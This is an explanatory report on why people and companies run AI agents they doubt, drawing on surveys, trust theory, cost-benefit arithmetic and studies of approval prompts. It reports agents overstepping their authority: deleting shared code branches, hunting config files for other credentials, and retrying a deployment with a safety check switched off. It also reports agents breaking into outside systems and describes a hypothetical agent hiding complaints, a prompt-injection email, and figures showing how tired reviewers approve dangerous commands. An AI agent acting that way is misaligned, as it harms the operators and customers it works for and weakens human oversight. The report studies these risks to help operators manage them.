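# Why People and Companies Run AI Agents They Do Not Fully Trust

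## Agents, operators and the gap between trust and use

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It reads and changes files, sends messages, runs other programs and moves money, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the reader to act on the answer. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it to work and decides what it may do. Oversight means whatever the operator does to notice, stop or undo the agent's actions.

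Many operators run agents that they do not fully trust. In the same surveys, company leaders say that they doubt the agents and that they intend to spend more on them. These answers can be consistent, because the gain may be larger than the likely damage, or the operator may have kept the agent away from anything that matters. Operators may also run agents because of habit, fatigue or competition.

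The owner of a bicycle shop with six staff might connect an agent to the shop's inbox, order records and payment account. When a customer asks where her new wheel is, the agent looks up the order and replies. It also issues refunds for returned items. The owner is the agent's operator. She could oversee it by having it ask her permission before it sends each reply, a request known as an approval prompt, or by looking through the sent folder on Fridays. She saves much less time than she had hoped if she reads every reply, but if she reads none, she may not find out about a bad refund until she checks her bank statement.

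### Four ways an agent can act against its operator

The owner has several things to worry about. In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a new safeguard for its programming agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions into four groups by their cause.

An overeager action serves the task but goes beyond what the operator authorised. For example, if the courier's website rejects the shop agent's login, the agent might find the owner's personal password in an old email and use that. The customer would get her wheel, but the owner hadn't authorised the agent to use that password. Anthropic keeps a log of such cases among its own staff. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a body of code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when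 the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. In another, the agent met a login error partway through a job and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. These actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much an action will affect. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's work for its own. In the bicycle shop, it might mistake the full customer list for a test list and send four thousand people a half-written message.

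In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the agent reads to make the agent do what the outsider wants. An inbox is an easy place to plant it because anyone can write to the shop. The sender might open with a complaint about a squeaking brake, then instruct the agent to forward last month's invoices to an unfamiliar address.

The last cause is misalignment, in which the agent pursues a goal that its operator did not intend. For example, the shop's agent might try to keep the number of open complaints low by deleting complaints before the owner sees them. Anthropic wrote that it did not see misalignment in practice at that time, although it tests every model it releases for it. Agents under test at AI companies have since broken into the systems of outside organisations, which is relevant to whether that is still true.

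The division is useful because "I don't trust it" can mean different things. An owner who fears overeager actions and honest mistakes doubts the agent's judgement. One who fears prompt injection distrusts the strangers who write to her. Only an owner who fears misalignment doubts the agent's goals. But the causes are hard to tell apart in a log of events. An invoice sent to the wrong address could be the result of any of them. Anthropic also describes an agent that tried to deploy new software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with the check switched off. The agent may have been too eager to achieve the operator's goal, or finishing may have become the agent's goal. An operator usually cannot observe what the agent was trying to do, so Anthropic's practical conclusion is to block the dangerous action whatever its cause.

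### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, trusting an agent can mean believing that it will behave well, or it can mean letting it act freely. The wide use of untrusted agents is less puzzling once we separate these two meanings.

The definition of trust that researchers cite most often comes from the study of people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control them. By this definition, the shop owner who reads every reply before it goes out is not showing trust, however much she uses the agent.

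Mayer and colleagues also distinguished being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. A supervisor may be willing to let an employee handle an important account, but she risks nothing until she hands it over. In their model, she compares her trust in the employee with the risk she perceives in the situation, and hands over the account if the trust is greater. A little trust is therefore enough when the stakes are low. Our shop owner can let the agent answer questions about opening hours even if she trusts it far too little to let it run the payroll.

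People can also work together without trust. In one of the paper's examples, an employee cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. People can also cooperate without trust when nothing important is at risk, when the other party happens to want the same outcome, or when they have no alternative. Punishment has no obvious equivalent for software, but the other conditions apply fairly well to agents. The owner can keep the agent away from the payment account, or she may have no other affordable way to get her email answered.

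It is less clear whether the 1995 definition fits an AI agent at all, since it was meant for parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with a will of their own. In the paper's contrasting example, a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk but has no other party to trust. An operator might or might not see an agent as having a will of its own. If she thinks of its errors as like bad weather, a loss that occurs at a certain rate and that she can plan for, she can run it without trusting it in this sense.

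Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. It treats trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the actual use of the machine. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Use also depends on how busy the person is, how confident she is of doing the job herself, and how much effort it takes to switch the machine on. So trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. The same framework covers the reverse case, an operator who doubts her agent but uses it because she has three hundred unanswered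 emails.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, later joined the two definitions. In *Trust Us*, they argue that people weigh how things would probably go with the AI against how they would probably go without it. A person can therefore have a low opinion of a system and still sensibly decide to use it, as when a driver stuck behind an accident follows a navigation system she thinks mediocre because staying on the motorway would be worse. *Trust Us* also warns that a survey question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures a person's opinion of the system, not her decision about using it, and that the two frequently conflict.

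In the rest of this report, "trust" means the operator's belief about how the agent will behave, and "reliance" means setting the agent to work.

### What company leaders say

The best-known figures on the gap come from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit within the Harvard Business Review Group. In July 2025 it surveyed 603 members of the magazine's audience who were involved in technology decisions at organisations that had at least considered using agents. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sponsored the research, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune. *From the Edge to the Core*, the resulting report, found that 6% of respondents said their organisation fully trusted agents to run core processes from end to end, such as purchasing, from choosing a supplier to making the final payment.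 86% expected their organisation to invest more in agents over the next two years, and 72% agreed that their organisation saw the benefits as outweighing the risks.

If 94% did not choose full trust and 86% expected to invest more, then at least 80% of the respondents did both. But the great majority of the 94% still trusted agents with something. Of all respondents, 43% said that their organisation trusted agents with limited or routine tasks only, and 39% with supervised uses or with complex processes outside the core of the business. Just 8% reported no trust for business operations, and 4% did not know. The options mix belief with use, because they combine a degree of trust with a type of task and, in one case, with supervision. A company that trusts agents with routine tasks and uses them for those tasks has no gap between trust and use. Many respondents were also judging something their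 organisation did not run, since 31% were still considering agents and another 10% had decided against them.

News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) summarises two surveys with similar findings by Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. The larger survey, part of Deloitte's 2026 report on AI in companies, covered 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. Only 21% said that their organisation had mature governance for agents, but 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. The smaller survey covered 501 senior leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. Seventy per cent named an inability to "trust and govern" agents as a barrier to wider use, while 43% of the organisations were expanding their deployments and 15% had reached full scale. Because that answer combines trust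 with governance, a leader who thinks the agents are unreliable would choose it, and so would one who merely has no rules for them.

All of that fieldwork came before the incidents at AI companies in the summer of 2026 became widely known. Two later surveys give some idea of what leaders said during that summer. The smaller is by the technology news site VentureBeat, which polls its readers and panel members. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes the August round, which had 140 respondents. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let some changes to live software go through after automated tests without human review, or were building towards that within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

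I would not rely heavily on a one-month swing in a poll of this size, especially as respondents were self-selected and differed between rounds. August's group also included more people with the final say over purchases, but the figure fell among those buyers alone too, from 88% to 61%. The summer's incidents are an obvious possible cause, but Plumb notes that the data do not establish one. Respondents' own bad experiences may also have contributed. Among those whose organisations test AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year.

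The larger survey, reported in EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), ran from 17 July to 19 August 2026. EY, an accounting and consulting group, designed it with the research firm Oxford Economics. It covered 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries, all at large organisations that already use agents, which makes the sample better for this question than one that includes people still considering them. In 41% of the organisations, agents could make or approve material business decisions; 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Yet 55% of respondents put the reliability or judgement of agents among their top three barriers to deployment.

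Those last figures, 41% and 55%, add up to less than 100%, so the companies that hand contracts to agents and the companies that think agents unreliable could in principle be entirely different.

### Why the surveys cannot show motives

The survey sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. In a foreword to the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services report, Workato's chief information officer writes of a "profound trust gap" and recommends closing it with "trusted orchestration", the kind of product Workato sells. A finding that trust is low while investment is rising suits such a company well. EY, which sells advice on controls, likewise reports that organisations with stronger controls over their agents see more savings, though its release describes the link as a correlation. These interests affect which questions go into a survey and which answers reach the headline, but they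 don't mean that anyone invented numbers.

A more basic problem is that the surveys don't define "trust". A respondent who says her organisation does not fully trust agents may be thinking of ordinary errors, prompt injection or misalignment, and each calls for a different explanation of why she uses them anyway. The little detail available points to the more mundane worries. When Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked about the main challenges in using agents, the most common answers were cybersecurity and privacy (31%) and the quality of the output data (23%). I see little in these surveys to suggest that most leaders suspect their agents of having goals of their own.

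The respondents also answered for whole organisations. Only 10% of the 603 worked in IT, about as many as worked in human resources and training. Someone in either department may know the company's spending plans well but not why a particular team gave an agent access to the customer database. To learn about motives, researchers would have to ask the people who made that choice or, better still, observe what they allow when the stakes change.

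The surveys show fairly well that companies are cautious. EY found that 83% of organisations use agents for lower-risk internal work, such as searching and summarising documents, about twice the share that let agents make material decisions. Deloitte's American survey found that many of the companies that have deployed agents at scale keep them to low-risk, low-return uses. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, surveyed more than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that only 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without a person's agreement.

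An agent can be very useful even when it does only minor work. Amplitude, a San Francisco software company described in the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services report, started its IT help desk agent on seven simple, low-impact jobs, such as adding new users to online teams. These jobs had made up 40% of the help desk's requests. A company presumably needs little trust to hand over such work, and the volume of requests gives it a clear reason to do so.

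Some organisations are less cautious, though, and let agents make important decisions despite having seen them go wrong. In the EY survey, 99% of organisations had seen an agent cause a problem or near miss in the past year that someone had to step in to handle, and 41% let agents make or approve material decisions, so at least 40% fell into both groups. The 99% includes cases where someone blocked a wrong action in time, and EY did not measure how serious the problems were, so some of these organisations may have had only near misses.

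## Weighing the gain against the expected loss

An operator may run an agent she distrusts because she judges it to be worth the risk. To check, she can estimate what the agent will gain her over a year, then subtract its price and the cost of her oversight. She compares the remainder with the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. If G is the gain, C the agent's price, O the cost of oversight, p the probability of the harm within the year and L its cost, the rule is to run the agent when

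G − C − O > p × L

L includes only what the operator herself would lose. Harm to her customers or to strangers counts toward L only if she cares about it or has to pay for it.

In an invented example, a woman owns a small firm that handles payroll for other companies. Her AI agent matches bank records and prepares payments, which saves her 10 hours a week after subtracting the time she spends checking its work. She values an hour at $80 and works 50 weeks a year, so the time saved is worth $40,000 a year. The agent costs $2,400 a year, which leaves $37,600.

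Suppose she fears that the agent will pay a client's wages into the wrong accounts, which would cost her $200,000. The break-even probability, at which the expected loss equals her net gain, is $37,600 ÷ $200,000, or 18.8% a year. If she thinks the true chance is lower, she should run the agent. If she fears instead that the agent will expose every client's bank details, which would cost her $5 million, the break-even probability is only 0.75% a year, or about once in 133 years.

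### Why fear and use are compatible

An operator who sees a 5% chance each year that her agent will lose her $200,000 could fairly say she doesn't trust it. But her expected loss is $10,000 a year, and she still comes out $27,600 ahead on average. If she faced the same 5% chance of losing $5 million, her expected loss would be $250,000 and she should switch the agent off. So we can't tell from an operator's fear alone whether running the agent is a mistake.

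Some evidence suggests that fear of agents and use of them go together. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of other worrying practices, were more likely than others to often approve some kinds of agent action without close review. Perhaps the heaviest users have the most to gain and also hear about the most incidents. The survey can't establish this, because it found only an association, in a sample that does not represent developers in general. Still, the finding fits poorly with the idea that people take risks with agents only because nobody has warned them.

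The payroll owner faces several possible harms, so she has to add up their expected losses. Say the agent makes small errors that cost her $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. She puts the chance of the $200,000 wage mistake at 2% a year, which adds $4,000, and the chance of the $5 million leak at 0.2%, which adds $10,000. The total is $17,600, which leaves her $20,000 ahead. But if the chance of the leak is 0.6%, the total rises to $37,600 and cancels her gain.

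She sees the small errors every month and probably complains about them, but they barely affect the answer. The answer depends mostly on whether the chance of a leak is 1 in 500 or 1 in 167, and her daily experience of the agent wouldn't help her tell which.

### How much time agents save

The gain is easier to measure than the risk, though people often misjudge it too. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can count what people produce.

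Early trials disagreed about whether AI speeds up software development. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at Google in which AI features cut the time 96 engineers spent on a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks in large software projects they already knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. AI increased the time taken by 19%, although the developers had forecast a 24% cut and afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

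Someone who misjudges how much time an agent saves can wrongly conclude that it is worth the risk. She might spend 40 hours on work with an agent and think it would have taken 50 without one, a saving of 10 hours. If the agent actually added 19% to her time, she would have finished in about 34 hours without it, so she would have lost about six hours by using it even if it could never do any harm.

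That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly useful as a warning about people's estimates. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, though both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

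These refusals spoiled the measurement, but they are evidence of how much some developers wanted to keep the tools. They turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than do half of it without AI. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it estimated the salaries with an AI model and partly because the employer, not the employee, receives most of the value of faster work.

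In the same survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The two can differ because people take on less valuable jobs when AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, when the project hardly needed one. If she counts all those days as time saved, she will set G too high. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

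### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence from inside one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

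Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, which is 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as much at the level of use they had reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, gave increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

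The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the researchers could not measure what the extra code was worth. They also describe their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually well suited to using AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

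Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The April figure comes to over $10,000 a year, more than four times what the payroll owner pays for her agent. If she paid that much, her net gain would fall to about $29,700 and her break-even probability for the $5 million loss would fall to 0.59%.

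Human review did not keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a rare large loss, which might not show up in such figures until it happened. The company kept O down by letting the share of changes reviewed by humans fall, but it may have raised p without knowing by how much.

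### From output to profit

More code benefits the operator only if it leads to something she can sell or use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared their activity. After adopting the full range of tools, up to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are small recorded changes to code. They also worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are finished versions for others to use.

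Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains. An agent can write code in minutes, but people still have to review it, combine it with other changes and decide when it is ready. If more code can't easily replace these steps, writing it faster mostly makes work pile up at the next step. They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may be useful without ever being released publicly.

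Some estimates from AI companies are much higher. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His colleagues at METR disagree, and his condition is demanding, given how much of the extra activity on GitHub never became a release.

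An average can also hide a few very good days. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These time estimates are rough because AI models made them. But an operator might reasonably accept many mediocre days for a few like that.

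Evidence on company profits is weaker. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Eighty per cent of respondents who use AI in their jobs said it had improved their productivity, but only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's profit before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant. Meanwhile, the share of large companies expanding their use of agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40%.

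These figures cover all uses of AI, including chatbots, and rely on respondents' own judgement of where profits came from. Some gains may take years to show up in profits. Others may never do so, because an employee who finishes early may relax instead of taking on more work. That benefits her and gives her a good reason to keep using the agent, but it does not offset her employer's losses from a data leak.

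If only a sixth of the payroll owner's saving turned into money, the same ratio as the 30% rise in releases to the 180% rise in commits, her $40,000 would shrink to about $6,700 and her net gain to about $4,300. The break-even probability would fall to 2.1% for the $200,000 mistake and to less than 0.1% for the $5 million leak. The ratio comes from programming and may be quite wrong for payroll. But with a ratio this low, an operator who would otherwise have come out ahead on average at any plausible risk of the $200,000 mistake would have to know that risk fairly well.

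### When the probability is unknown

The rule requires a value for p, and the payroll owner has no good way to find one. She can learn little from her own record because leaks are rare. If the true chance of a leak were 0.75% a year, the break-even level, she would have a 96% chance of going five years without one. If it were 3%, four times that level, she would still have an 86% chance. So most operators who should not be running the agent would go five years without a leak and conclude that they had been right to run it. They would notice the hours saved every week but would not notice the risk until a leak happened.

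She would need about 400 years without a leak to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.75%. A thousand firms running similar agents on similar work could collect that much experience in five months if they pooled their records and reported their leaks honestly. The record would become less useful each time a new model replaced the old one.

Past frequency is an even poorer guide when someone causes the harm on purpose. An attacker who plants instructions in an email will prefer to target an agent that can move a lot of money. So for prompt injection, p tends to rise with L, and giving an agent more access may increase both. A misaligned agent poses a similar problem, since it might behave well in routine work and badly only in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

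The operator can still use the break-even probability to judge how precisely she needs to know the risk. With a net gain of $37,600 and at most $200,000 to lose, she only has to be confident that the chance of a loss is below 18.8% a year, and a few months of ordinary use might reasonably persuade her. With $5 million to lose, she would have to distinguish 0.5% from 1%, which she can't do. She would learn more by finding out whether the agent could reach the clients' bank details.

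### Losses an operator could not survive

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000. That is sensible for an operator who can absorb the $5 million, but it understates the danger to one who can't. A bankrupt firm loses all its future earnings as well as the money, and its owner may lose her house.

Economists often allow for this by valuing each outcome by the logarithm of the wealth it leaves, so that a given sum matters more to someone who has less. Suppose the payroll owner is worth $5.5 million in total, including her firm. She should then run the agent if

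(1 − p) × ln(5,537,600) + p × ln(537,600) > ln(5,500,000)

The left side averages the logarithm of her wealth over two outcomes, a year with the gain and no leak and a year with both the gain and the leak. The right side is the logarithm of her wealth without the agent. The two sides are equal when p is about 0.29%, so her break-even probability is less than half the 0.75% that the simple rule gives. For a company worth $500 million, the same calculation gives almost exactly the simple rule's 0.75%.

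A large company can therefore accept a risk that a small one should refuse, even if both would gain and lose the same amounts. This may partly explain why Tinkoff and colleagues found large companies expanding their use of agents while the share of smaller ones doing so stayed at 22%, though large companies also have more staff and money. A large company loses some of this advantage if it runs a thousand agents on the same model, because a shared fault could make them all fail in the same week. The company has to be able to survive the combined loss.

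### Trying an agent early

An operator may also have good reason to try an agent that doesn't yet look worthwhile. Suppose the payroll owner thinks the agent has a one-in-four chance of saving her the full 10 hours a week and a three-in-four chance of saving her nothing. If she commits to it for a year, her average gain before costs is $10,000. After subtracting the $2,400 price and the $17,600 expected loss calculated earlier, she is $10,000 worse off on average.

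Suppose she can first test the agent for three months on copies of old records, at a cost of $4,000 in fees and time. If it saves nothing, she drops it. If it works, she is $20,000 better off each year, or $60,000 over three years. A one-in-four chance of $60,000 is worth $15,000, which is more than the trial costs. This reasoning holds only if she is willing to stop and the trial keeps the agent away from real payments.

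Published averages are a poor substitute for such a trial, because the gain depends on who is using the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model read the transcripts and rated how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions succeeded, with hard evidence such as passed tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Many of the other sessions were partly successful or lacked hard evidence. Anthropic sells the tool and did not observe whether anyone went on to use the work. But by this measure, knowledge of the subject mattered more than training in programming, so the payroll owner might do better than she expects.

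Starting early is more valuable if people get better with practice. At the company with the doubling target, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and twice as many after nine months. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of model improvements over the same period. Demirer and colleagues tried to do so by following people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. These users' gains levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Users of an older autocomplete tool whose model stayed the same showed no such rise. This suggests that better models explain most of the later gain. If so, an operator who waits will get much of that gain without running the less capable agents first.

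A trial is also much better at measuring the gain than the danger. After three months the payroll owner will know fairly well how many hours the agent saves and how often it makes small mistakes. But even if she ran it on live accounts with a 3% yearly chance of a leak, she would have a 99% chance of seeing no leak in those three months.

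## What human approval costs and what it catches

An operator can decide how closely to oversee an agent. More checking should lower the expected loss, but it uses up the time the agent was meant to save. Economists studied the same choice about supervising people long before AI agents existed.

### Agency costs

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling asked what it costs people to have someone else make decisions for them. Their main case was a company manager who spends the shareholders' money. A manager who owns the whole company pays the full price of a grander office, but one who owns a tenth of it pays only ten cents on the dollar and will probably want a grander office. The shareholders can spend money on audits, budgets and rules to restrain him, which Jensen and Meckling called monitoring costs. The manager may also incur bonding costs, which is money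 he spends to reassure the shareholders, for instance by guaranteeing compensation if he breaks the rules. The residual loss is what his choices still cost the shareholders despite these measures. Agency costs are the sum of all three.

Shareholders who want to keep this sum low won't try to eliminate all the waste. Suppose an hour of auditing costs $80. The auditors look at the most suspicious accounts first, and an hour spent on those may prevent $500 of waste. Later hours prevent less, and the shareholders should stop paying for more when the next hour would prevent only $60. They still expect the manager to waste some of their money, but preventing that would cost them more than they lose to it.

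Answering approval prompts is a monitoring cost for the operator. The agent has no money to put up as a guarantee of its behaviour, so the closest thing to bonding comes from its seller, which may pay outsiders to test it. The residual loss is the harm the operator lets through because stopping it would take too much time or money.

Approval prompts don't deter misconduct the way audits do. A manager who knows that auditors check one expense claim in twenty has a reason to be honest about all of them. An AI agent has no job to lose, and it often starts its next session with no memory of the last refusal. A prompt is therefore useful mainly when the operator refuses a harmful action.

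### How often users refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that an automated check would take over most approvals, reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, in which the agent works without asking for permission. 62% of users have at some point either used bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. About half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules to allow certain shell commands. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program also allows one that deletes a folder.

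An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably about safe, routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, so they are willing to disagree with it. A plan describes the whole job, so the user can tell whether it is the job she wanted, whereas a prompt interrupts her partway through to ask about one command. Some of the difference in rejection rates must also come from people rejecting plans they merely dislike.

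To find out how many dangerous actions people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if they did.

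Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers refused six commands that the automated check let through. If a person had reviewed every command alongside the check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and the other 110 would have got past both.

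### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the same announcement promotes agents that can run for hours unattended, so the company has an interest in finding that human approval works badly. It also doesn't list the planted commands, which means outsiders can't judge whether they happened to be easy for the automated check to catch.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer about to lose a month of her work might read a prompt more carefully than someone in a practice environment, who may assume that nothing there matters. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Tiredness may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Most controlled studies of oversight also use artificial checking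 tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI in real work. Anthropic did look at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious unintended harm more often under manual approval, but nobody had assigned those users to one mode or the other.

A very different test produced a much higher catch rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participant had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped.

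Several differences could explain the gap. Yan described every action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. The overreach was also fairly mild, so some approvals were probably sincere. When the assistant wanted to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it. Yan's participants had no real money or messages at risk, and Anthropic's testers had no real code at risk. The catch rate probably depends heavily on how rare the harmful actions are and how clearly the prompt describes them, so an operator shouldn't assume that either figure applies to her own agent.

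### What each catch costs

A freelance programmer whose agent sends her 200 approval prompts each working day would get 50,000 a year. If she spent 10 seconds on each, a reasonable guess since Yan's participants took about 8, the prompts would take up 139 hours a year. If she valued her time at $80 an hour, that would cost her about $11,100.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, five of the 50,000 are harmful. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, she stops an average of 0.68 of them a year, so each catch costs her about $16,300. That cost depends heavily on the catch rate.

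| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped per year | Cost of each catch |
|---|---|---|
| 59.6% (Yan's participants, approving every action) | 2.98 | $3,700 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 0.85 | $13,100 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers, overall) | 0.68 | $16,300 |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts) | 0.25 | $44,400 |

At a 13.6% catch rate, the prompts are worth her time only if the average harmful action would cost her more than $16,300. If it would cost $5,000, the prompts save her $3,400 a year but cost her $11,100. She would then do better to turn them off and accept the full $25,000 a year in expected damage, provided the agent is worth more than that to her.

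If the average harmful action would cost $50,000, the prompts save her $34,000, so she should keep them if she runs the agent. But she would still lose an average of $216,000 a year to the harmful actions she misses, so she should probably stop running it. In this example, prompts are the right choice only for someone who could lose a lot to harmful actions and gains enough from the agent to accept most of those losses. Everyone else should either run the agent without prompts or not run it.

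These figures depend on the invented harm rate. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, each catch would cost only about $1,600. The figures also leave out the time the agent spends waiting. An agent that needs an answer every few minutes can't work overnight or while its operator is at lunch. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests than others, though the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it.

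If the programmer already has an automated check, her own review is worth much less. In the experiment, human reviewers would have added six catches in 1,053. At that rate, she would get about 0.03 extra catches a year for the same $11,100, or $390,000 per catch. She could refuse to pay that and still think the agent could wreck her files.

### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumes that the programmer can give every request the same attention, however many she reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that she can't, and compares a safeguard that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is tired and keeps clicking "approve" (approval fatigue), so a dangerous action late in the queue gets less attention than it would have among five. If each harmless prompt uses up attention that a harmful one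 will need, an operator may catch more harmful actions by reviewing fewer requests, even though most people would call the safeguard with five hundred safer.

Suppose the programmer saw only the 1,000 riskiest requests each year, and these included four of the five harmful ones. Spending a full minute on each would cost her about $1,330. If she caught half of the four, each catch would cost about $670. But she would need a reliable way to pick out those 1,000 requests, and the fifth harmful action would still go through without her seeing it.

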